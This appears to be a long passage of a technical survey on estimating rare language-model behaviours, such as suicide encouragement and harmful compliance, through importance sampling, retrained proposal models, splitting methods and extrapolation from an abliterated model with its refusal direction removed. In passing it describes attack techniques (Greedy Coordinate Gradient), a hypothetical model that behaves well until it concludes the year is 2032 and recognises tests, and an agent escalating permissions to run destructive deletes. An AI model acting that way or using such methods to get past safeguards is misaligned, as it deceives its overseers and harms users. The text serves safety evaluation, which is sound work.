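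In 3.4 million default replies, the model encouraged suicide about once in every 4,500 replies and claimed to have a body about once in every 1,200. These rates are not especially low for the benchmark, but every method did worse on these two behaviors than on the main tasks, partly because the replies are longer.

The suicide task is the only task where the explicit instruction never reached the 10% hit rate, although the model does the same thing unprompted once in 4,500 replies. Perhaps a direct instruction triggers a refusal that doesn't occur in the spontaneous cases. gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that helps build the steering vectors, refused to write the material for this behaviour, so Xun and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead.

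On both behaviours, the prompts EB-JC selected had a far lower reverse KL than steering. Fine-tuning, the best method on the main tasks at high budgets, did not work well here when the required hit rate was 10%. For suicide encouragement, it trained on 696 real hits for 814 epochs, and only checkpoints that had overfitted those replies reached that rate. When the required rate was 1%, much earlier checkpoints qualified. Fine-tuning then had the lowest KL in both directions for claims of a physical body, and the lowest reverse KL for suicide encouragement.

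### Short replies, simple rules and unseen hits

Most of the simplifications in the main benchmark make the problem easier. Replies are only 50 tokens long, so differences have little room to build up. The text rules classify every reply correctly, so the results contain no judge errors, which can dominate a weighted estimate. Each conversation has one user message and one answer, with no reasoning or tools. Xun and colleagues expect a method that does badly under these conditions to do badly in harder ones too, and the results for the two judged behaviours support this.

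The simplifications could also make prompting look worse than it is in other settings. With a 50-token limit, the behaviour has to appear almost at once, and the bare instructions require it in the first sentence. In a longer answer, a prompt could let it appear wherever the default model would put it. Text rules also count accidental matches. In one default reply to the "get sandbagged" question, the small model gives "get yourself fucked" next to "get rid of" as an example of an informal phrase. No persona is likely to reproduce a slip like that, because it has no motive or theme. A larger model's rare misbehaviour may more often have a recognisable cause, such as a misread request, which a prompt could imitate. The tests on larger models don't show whether this is true, since they used text rules too.

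DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the candidate prompts without seeing any default hits, and nobody revised the best prompts after comparing their replies with real ones. The plateau at 100,000 inferences therefore applies to prompts written without real examples, and adding more such prompts didn't help. A writer who had read five of the default model's profane definitions of "get sandbagged" would probably not have asked for shouting, but finding five takes about 90,000 default draws.

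## Low-probability estimation over random inputs

The rates in PosteriorBench describe random replies to a fixed message. Other research makes the model's output deterministic and estimates how often a randomly drawn message leads to a particular rare output.

This research began for language models in October 2024 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set out a small, exact version of the problem and tested four methods on it. Similar work on image classifiers dates from 2019.

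### ARC's version of the problem

The tester has a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a test C that returns 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity to estimate is

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

Wu and Hilton chose about the simplest behaviour possible, which occurs when the model's most likely next token is a chosen target, such as "tree". A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the most likely token is the one with the highest logit.

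The experiments used eight input distributions, with inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. One produces hexadecimal strings, another English words in random order, and a third fragments of Python code that end in a colon. Tokens are drawn independently, so the probability of an input is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but most inputs are gibberish. The models were three small transformers with one, two and four layers.

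To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They randomly chose up to 256 targets with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 model runs. That many random inputs would contain 0.66 hits on average for the most common targets and 0.00007 for the rarest.

### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

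Two of the four methods use importance sampling. Their estimator is the same as in persona reweighting, except that the weight covers the input tokens instead of the response tokens.

**Independent-token gradient sampling** changes how often each token appears at each position. The gradient of the target's logit shows roughly how much that logit would rise if a different token took the position. Averaging these gradients over a batch of inputs gives each token a score s, and the proposal draws the token with probability proportional to

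(its probability under D) × e^(s/T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the scores change how often each token appears. At T = 1, if one token scores 2 points higher than another, the ratio of its frequency to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. The scores and the inputs depend on each other, so the method updates both over 256 batches.

**Metropolis–Hastings sampling** can also handle combinations of tokens. If the target appears only when the last two tokens match, separate frequencies for each position can't express that. This method therefore scores the whole input, and its proposal gives each input a probability proportional to

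(its probability under D) × e^(target's logit/T).

Drawing from this distribution directly is impractical, so the method takes a random walk through inputs. Each step picks one position, uses the gradient to suggest a new token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk match the distribution in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the steps from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a technique for finding text that gets past a model's safeguards. They note that any method of finding bad inputs can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights.

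### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activations or its logits, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. Neither searches for an input that produces the target.

**The Gaussian logit difference** is a simple baseline. For each input, it records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the chance of a gap of zero. In their tests, Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula, with constants fitted to known probabilities.

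**Quadratic logit decomposition** works with the final activations, a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes the logits. The method rescales each list, then splits it into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. The rescaling makes these two parts uncorrelated. The method then pairs the component from every input with the remainder from every input. From 65,000 inputs, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. The method uses sorting to avoid checking them one at a time.

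The gain depends on how evenly the component and the remainder contribute to the target's logit. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent normal variables whose weighted sum must exceed a threshold. For a one-in-a-billion event, the method needs about 32,000 samples if the variables have equal weight and 100,000 if one has twice the weight of the other. If only one matters, the method needs a billion samples, the same as naive sampling.

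### How the four methods compared

Write P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the Itakura–Saito loss,

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1,

which is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate P̂ with aP̂^c + b before scoring it, and chose the constants a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other targets.

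| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token gradient sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents naive sampling, which would estimate zero for almost every target. Both importance samplers had a lower average loss than both extrapolation methods at every model size. Metropolis–Hastings sampling did best on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

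These successes are modest. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors in the logarithm, which are easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, Metropolis–Hastings estimates were typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 9 for quadratic logit decomposition and 14 for the constant guess. All three figures come after a correction that used known answers. The results varied a lot between input distributions, and for Spanish text on the same model, Metropolis–Hastings did worse than quadratic logit decomposition.

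### When the search finds nothing

If importance sampling never finds an input that produces the target, there is nothing to weight and the estimate is exactly zero. Wu and Hilton conclude that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding such an input.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC's summary of the work, gives the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits, and there is no practical way to find a text with a given hash. Yet the probability of a given hash is easy to estimate. If the bits behave as if random, it is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

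Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes an example closer to AI safety, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it invented newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might spot inconsistencies and recognise the test. Hilton suggests randomising details the testers can't predict, such as the president's name, so that at least some of the possible newspapers would be convincing.

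Suppose the model checks three such details, and each check passes for 1 in 1,000 newspapers, independently of the others. In 100,000 newspapers, each check would pass about 100 times, but almost certainly no newspaper would pass all three. Importance sampling might find no hits. A tester who could see the three checks inside the model could multiply their rates to get 1 in a billion.

ARC also hopes to train models to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. With importance sampling, that amounts to training on the bad inputs the search has found, which developers already do. Extrapolation might let developers reduce the risk without first finding a bad input.

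Persona reweighting has the same weakness. If no prompt brings out the behaviour, the tester has no hits to weight, and both the estimate and its apparent error are zero. Suppose the default rate is 1 in a million, and the best of 50 prompts raises it only to 1 in 100,000. A thousand draws from each prompt, or 50,000 in total, would then give at most half a hit on average, so the tester would probably report zero.

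For the 2032 model, even a correct estimate near zero could mislead, because the danger lies in a different input from the tester's message.

### What extrapolation has to assume

Extrapolation can give a positive estimate without any hits only because it makes an assumption about the unsampled part of the distribution. Quadratic logit decomposition treats the component and the remainder as independent, although the rescaling guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. If they aren't independent, more samples can't correct the resulting error. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off at a higher loss than the importance samplers.

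The normal distribution did even worse. Hilton says that ARC first tried to model the logits as normal, but a curve that fitted most of the data didn't fit the tails well.

The test favoured importance sampling in one respect. Every target had already occurred among 4.3 billion random inputs, so triggering inputs existed and were not extraordinarily rare. The results show which methods work when a search is feasible, but they are little guide to cases like the hash function. In those cases, though, nobody can check an extrapolated estimate by sampling, so the tester has to trust the assumption behind it.

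Both kinds of method are also far from estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, and that the behaviours people fear involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### The July 2026 re-evaluation

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark with a new score and a new extrapolation method. They object that the original correction relied on known probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Their score applies to the raw estimates:

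P^(α−2) × ∫ (t − P)/(t + ε)^α dt, for t from P to P̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both have a loss of about 3.0. An optional factor gives the rarest targets more weight.

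The new method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting, reaches the rare event in stages:

1. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs, and measure how close each comes to producing the target.
2. Keep the closest 40%, and copy them at random until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move every copy by up to 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below the cutoff. The steps follow a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t) that approximates ordinary activations.
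4. Repeat with a higher cutoff until it reaches the point where the target has the highest logit, then multiply the surviving fractions.

A probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is close to a billionth.

The original ranking did not survive. The table gives average losses, rounded:

| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,500 |
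| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,000, 860 |
| Independent-token gradient sampling | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

The importance samplers came last mainly because they often returned zero. At α = 1.5, the formula gives a penalty of about 3,400 for an estimate of zero when the true probability is 1 in 100,000, over a thousand times the penalty for a tenfold error. This penalty depends on ε, and Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the importance samplers' scores fall steeply as ε grows. The original correction used known answers to replace zeros with reasonable small numbers, whereas the new score treats a zero as an estimate that the event is impossible. A tester who took a zero to mean "too rare to find" would judge importance sampling less harshly.

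Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the original code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved the method's results. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the same routine but didn't expect them to matter.

Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, so it is the better of the two extrapolation methods when underestimates are worse than overestimates. Multilevel splitting, the other method, has less bias but more scatter. The standard deviation of its errors across targets was 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and input distribution. Repeated runs on the same target usually agreed to within about 0.1 orders of magnitude, so repeating a run would not reveal a large error. Multilevel splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as quadratic logit decomposition, and 3 to 7 times as long as the importance samplers.

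Splitting's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table, because the reference value for a target with a probability of 1 in a billion is based on only about four hits. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest hits, splitting no longer beat quadratic logit decomposition at every model size under the symmetric score.

They also tested how much the assumed tail affects the estimates, using 12 targets for hexadecimal strings. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. One estimate was that far off with the t distribution from the main experiments, and none were with an even heavier tail. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions, but a tester wouldn't know in advance whether it would matter.

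ARC has since moved to simpler networks with random weights. According to the summary of Hilton's talk, ARC's researchers conjecture that calculating from a network's structure can match random sampling on anything sampling can estimate. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu and colleagues in which such calculations beat sampling on wide random networks, including for some rare events. Trained language models remain much harder to handle this way.

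### Forecasting the worst query

In deployment, both the messages and the replies vary. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) accounted for both by measuring the behavior's rate for each of a small set of user queries and forecasting the highest rate in a much larger set. Their "elicitation probability" is the default rate p(S) for one query.

The forecast has four steps:

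1. Measure the rate p for each query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each rate to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the scores and the logarithm of the fraction of queries at or above each one.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n to forecast the highest rate among n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the extremes of big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose tail gives a straight line on this scale.

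Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has a rate of 10⁻⁸ and the top 1 in 1,000 has a rate of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the line implies that it shrinks by a quarter of its current value with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries and about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400, for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a log-normal curve fitted to all the rates. They report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude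 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

They also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply when each query gets a single reply,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance that at least one query produces the rare behavior can be high even if the rate for each query is low. With 500,000 queries at 1 in 100,000 each, it is over 99%. Forecasts that started from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

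In another test, the inputs were 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability, across these prompts, that the model would answer a multiple-choice question with a misaligned option, such as a power-seeking one. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts were part of the deployment being studied, so the rates needed no reweighting.

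All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation set. They also cover at most 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation set, far short of billions of queries a day.

#### Where reweighted rates could help

The forecast requires a rate for each query, and one reply per query gives only a yes or no. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by computing the probability of one exact sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but misses every paraphrase. For a broader test, they counted replies that contained a keyword, using 100 or 500 samples for each of 10,000 queries. They suggest importance sampling as a less computationally intensive option, and the rates that Angell and colleagues obtained by steering are the kind the forecast requires. Parulekar and Liu propose multilevel splitting for the same purpose, but their version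 averages over inputs, so it doesn't give a rate for a particular query.

Persona reweighting could also supply these rates, but its errors would carry over into the forecast. If a persona made both rates in the example above 50 times too low, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 30 times too low. If only the lower rate were 50 times too low, the line would be too steep, and the forecast would be about 12 times too *high*. Fitting ten points reduces the effect of one bad estimate, but it can't remove an error that changes steadily with the rate. A persona that covers the behaviour well on easy queries and badly on hard ones would produce that kind of error.

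## Other ways to reach rare outputs

A persona prompt is one way to make rare replies to a fixed message common enough to study. Any other change to the sampling also works if the tester can calculate its effect and correct for it. Angell and colleagues steered the model's activations. Other researchers have retrained the model, rewritten finished replies piece by piece, or made extra copies of promising partial replies. Another method uses no correction and instead extrapolates from a less safe model.

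### Retraining the model to misbehave

Iterative Unalignment, which Yang and colleagues released in September 2026, trains a copy of the default model to show the behaviour and uses the copy as the proposal. The training uses LoRA, which adds small adjustable matrices to the copy. The final estimate is the same kind of weighted average as with a persona prompt.

At first, the tester can't use hits to guide the training, because a batch of 128 replies will contain none if the default rate is one in a billion. The tester instead supplies a surrogate, a formula that gives a useful value for every reply, and the software uses those values to calculate which way to adjust the copy. If the behaviour is using a certain word, the surrogate is the log-probability of that word at each position, averaged over the reply. This average rises as the word becomes more likely, even if the word never appears.

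Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample 128 replies from the current copy.
2. Compute the surrogate for each reply, and subtract λ times a penalty. The penalty adds up, over all tokens, the reverse KL between the copy's next-token probabilities and the default model's.
3. Adjust the copy to increase the result.
4. Raise λ if the effective sample size is below a target, and lower it if it is above.

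Step 4 uses the effective sample size of the whole batch until a tenth of the replies are hits, then the effective sample size of the hits alone. The tester stops after 300 steps and draws new replies for the estimate.

The variance of the estimate depends on chi-square, but a penalty on chi-square is hard to estimate from a batch. Its largest contributions come from hits that the copy almost never writes, and a batch usually contains none of these. A penalty on reverse KL depends mainly on replies the copy does write, so it can be estimated much more accurately. It still can't restore a route that the surrogate leaves out, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

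They therefore want a surrogate to favour every form of the behaviour, even if it also favours some misses. Their example is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate based only on the delete command would also favour attempts without the permissions, which would waste some draws. A surrogate that covered only one of several possible delete commands would be worse, because the estimate would probably leave out the others. For the same reason, a persona prompt that is too broad does less harm than one that is too narrow.

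#### Results down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of the events, a given word appeared in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. They compared how much sampling was needed to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate (a quantile log error of 1).

For words with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, the method needed 1,750 times less compute than naive sampling at 10 tokens and 949 times less at 50 tokens. The average gain stayed above 800 times at every accuracy level plotted. These figures include the compute used for training. Without it, the gain at 50 tokens would be about 84,000 times, since naive sampling needed 92 million draws.

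Training one copy took roughly as much compute as 100,000 naive draws of that length. It therefore makes little sense for a behaviour that naive sampling could measure with fewer draws than that. Combinations of words show where the method starts to pay off:

| Words that must appear within 10 tokens | Default rate | Naive draws | Draws from the trained copy | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
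| "the", "was", "people", in that order | 1 in 9,700 | 29,000 | 256 | 0.42 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |

The last event is three times as common as the one above it, but it needed more than three times as many draws from the copy. Three words can appear in six orders, and the listed order accounts for only about a third of the hits. A copy that learned mostly that order would write the others too rarely. Real misbehaviour probably has many more than six forms, so the gains for single words likely overstate the gains for real misbehaviour.

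The weights were also harder to control on the larger model. For 10-token replies and rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, Gemma-2 needed about 1,450 draws after training, roughly four times as many as GPT-2. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's vocabulary, which is five times as large, may partly explain this. Both models are tiny by current standards, but checking the estimates took so much sampling that testing larger models was impractical.

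The method requires access to the model's weights, the software to train them, and a surrogate, none of which a persona prompt needs. A surrogate for a word is easy to write, but it is less clear what formula's value would rise smoothly as a reply comes closer to something like encouraging self-harm. Yang and colleagues chose events with informative surrogates to study the training on its own.

#### A shortcut for single words

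To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues needed accurate reference rates for words that might appear once in a billion replies. They got them from ordinary replies, with no proposal at all. At each position in a reply, the model assigns a probability to the target word v, whether or not it goes on to write it. Since v can appear for the first time at only one position,

p(S) = E_p[Σₜ p(v | earlier tokens) × 1[v has not yet appeared]].

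If the model gives the word a probability of 1 in 50 million at every position in an ordinary 50-token reply, that reply contributes 1 in a million to the average. Every reply contributes something, so an estimate is possible even when no sampled reply contains the word. For the rarest reported words, the estimated relative error of the reference was 0.74% on GPT-2 at 50 tokens and 1.3% on Gemma-2 at 10 tokens.

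A tester interested in a single token should probably try using the model's next-token probabilities before writing any persona prompts. This might well have worked for some of PosteriorBench's behaviours, such as the word "goblin", with some adjustment for words that span several tokens. The estimate can still be noisy if the word is likely only after some other rare text. The method doesn't work for a judge model's verdict, because next-token probabilities don't include the probability that a judge will call the whole reply harmful.

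### Rewriting replies in small steps

Dorman and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML 2026, borrowed their method from the physics of molecules. It starts from a finished reply and changes it again and again, so that the sequence of replies drifts towards the rare behaviour. It needs a score φ that says how strongly any reply shows the behaviour. The target is a tilted distribution,

p_λ(y) = e^(−λφ(y)) × p(y)/Z(λ),

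where a negative λ favours high scores, and Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To sample from this distribution, the software cuts the current reply at a random point, keeps the beginning and generates a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new reply by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. If the default model writes the ending and the length stays the same, the token probabilities cancel, and the chance of acceptance is the smaller of 1 and e^(−λ × change in φ). With λ = −0.5, the software always accepts a reply with a higher φ, and accepts one whose φ is 4 points lower with probability e^(−2), or about 14%.

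A single strong tilt would produce only extreme replies, with no link to the default rate. The software therefore runs several such chains, from λ = 0 (the default model) to strong tilts, and pools their samples. This is umbrella sampling. If chain j supplies a share αⱼ of the pool, the weight of a reply is

w(y) = 1 / Σⱼ [αⱼ × e^(−λⱼφ(y))/Z(λⱼ)].

The default model's probability p(y) has cancelled out, so the tester needs only the score of each reply and the constants Z. Each unknown constant is an average over the pooled samples, which gives as many equations as unknowns. The software solves them together, with Z(0) = 1 fixing the scale. This works only if the chains overlap, so that a chain of slightly unusual replies connects the ordinary ones to the very unusual ones.

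The resulting estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the true rate as the chains get longer. It is biased for chains of a fixed length, unlike the estimate from persona reweighting.

Dorman and colleagues tried the method on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They asked how often it writes text that a standard readability formula rates as very hard to read, and how often it writes text with an unusually high or low probability. Both scores change gradually as the text changes, so they can guide the chain toward rare outputs. A yes-or-no test for a behaviour gives every miss the same score, so the chain would move among ordinary replies with no guidance toward the behaviour. Dorman and colleagues suggest that a score that correlates with the behaviour and takes less compute could guide the chain.

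When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their word events, it estimated the rates of moderately common words accurately. It found no hits for words with rates below about 1 in 100,000, even with 1.38 times the compute of one of their own estimates, including training. They think small edits rarely lead from one isolated group of hits to another. However, Yang and colleagues developed a rival method, and word events vary less gradually than readability, so this method may do better with a score that suits it.

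### Guiding partial replies with learned predictions

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many replies in parallel, repeating two steps until every reply is complete. It extends each partial reply by one token, then resamples by copying partial replies with high weights and dropping some with low weights (*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026).

The hard part is judging a reply before it is finished. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a twist function for this, which predicts how a partial reply will turn out. For a rare behaviour, the ideal twist ψ is the probability that a reply with this beginning will end up as a hit. With the ideal twist, the software could choose each token with probability

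p(token | earlier tokens) × ψ(earlier tokens and this one)/ψ(earlier tokens),

and every finished reply would be an exact draw from the behaviour posterior.

But before the first token, the ideal twist equals p(S), the quantity being estimated. Computing it requires summing over all possible continuations, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible replies of just 10 tokens.

A rough twist is still useful. At each step, a partial reply gets the weight

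[p(token)/q(token)] × ψ(after the token)/ψ(before it),

where q is the distribution that the software used to choose the token. At the start ψ is 1, and at the end the software replaces it with 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Multiplying the average weights of all the steps gives an unbiased estimate of p(S), whether the twist is good or bad. A bad twist makes the estimate noisier. The tester can write one by hand, for example by rewarding partial replies that contain certain words, or train one.

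Training also needs hits. Zhao and colleagues use a contrastive method, which learns from the difference between samples of the target distribution and other samples, so it has nothing to contrast if ordinary sampling never produces a hit. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* reports the same difficulty when the desired outputs are unlikely under the original model. Its remedy is to retrain the model repeatedly on its own guided outputs, so that the desired outputs become more likely. To estimate a default rate this way, a tester would still have to weight the outputs by their probability under the original model.

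An adaptive multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo followed in August 2026. Multilevel methods, like the splitting that Parulekar and Liu used, reach a very rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a rate of 1 in 100,000 could become five steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. With twists, the tester would probably train the first one on replies that pass a low threshold, since ordinary sampling can produce those, and then use it to find replies that pass the next threshold. This requires a graded score, but the tester can start without any examples of the rare output.

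### Copying promising beginnings

Weighted Ensemble, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, also copies some partial replies and drops others, but the default model writes every token and the method requires no training. At several checkpoints, it sorts the partial replies into bins by how promising they look. It then gives each bin about the same number of replies and divides the bin's total weight equally among them.

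Suppose the software starts 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 0.001. At the only checkpoint, 10 of them have turned hostile and 990 have not. One in 100 hostile beginnings ends in an insult, and non-hostile ones almost never do, so the default rate of insults is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

| Bin | Replies before | Total weight | Replies after | Weight of each | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
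| Hostile | 10 | 0.01 | 500 | 0.00002 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 990 | 0.99 | 500 | 0.00198 | 0 |

Each hostile beginning now has about 50 copies, and the default model writes a separate ending for each copy. Five insults, each with a weight of 0.00002, give an estimate of 0.0001, which is the default rate. The relative error is about 55%, because the number of hostile beginnings and the number of insults both vary by chance. Naive sampling with 1,000 replies would produce 0.1 insults on average, with a relative error of over 300%, and would need about 33,000 replies to match the splitting method's error.

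This calculation has no likelihood ratio because every token is sampled from the model's default distribution. A persona changes the token probabilities, so that method needs an importance weight to correct for the change. Here the software changes only how many times it continues a given beginning. If it makes 50 copies of a beginning and gives each a fiftieth of the original weight, the expected total stays the same. The tester therefore needs no log-probabilities, and Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins.

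Badly chosen bins do less damage than a badly chosen persona. With N replies and M bins of equal size, each reply's weight is at most about M/N, compared with 1/N in naive sampling. If the software wrongly puts the beginnings of quoted lyrics in the ordinary bin, quotations become at most M times rarer in the sample than in naive sampling, whereas the nasty persona in the earlier two-route example made them 9,000 times rarer.

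Splitting can only copy beginnings that the default model has already written. If a model complies with a harmful request only when its reply starts with a word it picks once in 100,000 tries, a run of 1,000 replies will almost never contain that word, and there will be nothing to copy. A persona prompt can make that word common. Splitting works best when a reply moves towards the behaviour in several steps, none of them very unlikely.

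#### How much splitting saved

Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, looking for toxic endings to a story about a strange cabinet. The reference rate was 1.24 in 100,000, based on about a million naive draws and so only about 13 hits. The team gave each method 14,336 samples per run and summarised the results over 40 runs. The last row below is calculated from the reference rate.

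| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, bins from activations, then from the score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, bins from the score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Steering, as in Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
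| Naive sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |

The toxicity score alone makes poor bins because it measures how toxic the text is so far, and most toxic stories begin harmlessly. The better version first groups partial replies by the model's internal activations, which seem to hold some information about the rest of the reply, and switches to the toxicity score later.

Even the better version of Weighted Ensemble still needed half as many draws as naive sampling to reach the same variance. The score-only version needed two to three times as many as naive sampling. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and steering also did worse than naive sampling by this measure, although standard deviations from 40 such runs are unreliable. Variance doesn't capture the whole benefit, because a naive run of this size would find nothing 84% of the time, while the better version nearly always found something. The table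 covers one prompt and shows one of the better settings of several that Liu and colleagues tried.

They also tried three harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. The version with activations came closest to the reference rate on all three, ahead of steering and twisted sequential Monte Carlo. But these behaviours weren't rare. For a disinformation request with a rate of 2.6%, Weighted Ensemble's estimates had a spread of 0.52 percentage points, about the same as the 0.50 that simple counting would give with as many draws. The spread was clearly smaller than counting would give only for the rarest request, which was about illegal goods and had a rate of 1 in 400. For that request, the spread was 0.07 points, against 0.16 for counting, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no hits.

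#### Changing the definition afterwards

The samples don't favour any one definition of the behaviour by design, so the tester can reuse them if the definition changes. Liu and colleagues ran each method for one toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold so that more stories counted. The reference rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. From the old samples, Weighted Ensemble with its activation bins estimated 28.5, but twisted sequential Monte Carlo estimated only 11.3 and steering 12.1.

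They point out that an ideal proposal for the old definition would never write the newly added stories, so no weight could recover them. A persona prompt avoids this problem in principle, because it gives every reply some probability and so keeps the estimate unbiased. But in practice, a persona written to bring out insults will probably give too low an estimate if the tester later decides to count sarcasm too.

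### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, from May 2026, relies on a model that shows the behaviour often. Its developers used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" version of it, which lacks the internal direction associated with refusing. To generate each token, the software runs both models on the same text and mixes their logits:

mixed logits = α × original + (1 − α) × abliterated.

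At α = 0 the mixture is the abliterated model, and at α = 1 it is the original. The tester starts near the original and lowers α in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 replies at each step, until at least half comply with the harmful request. The tester then raises α again, sampling up to 100 replies per step, and stops at the first step where no replies comply. Finally, the tester fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends it to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 1 in 10 at α = 0.6 and 1 in 100 at α = 0.7, the extrapolated rate at α = 1 is 1 in 100,000.

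The test used harmful requests from the HarmBench collection that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to separate the requests that got at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries from those that got none. The extrapolation matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies. It also did better than importance sampling with the abliterated model as the proposal, but that comparison used whole replies from the abliterated model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues found helpful.

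Sorting requests into two groups is easier than estimating their rates. A method that made every rate 50 times too low would sort them just as well, so the factor of 30 doesn't measure how accurate the extrapolated rates are.

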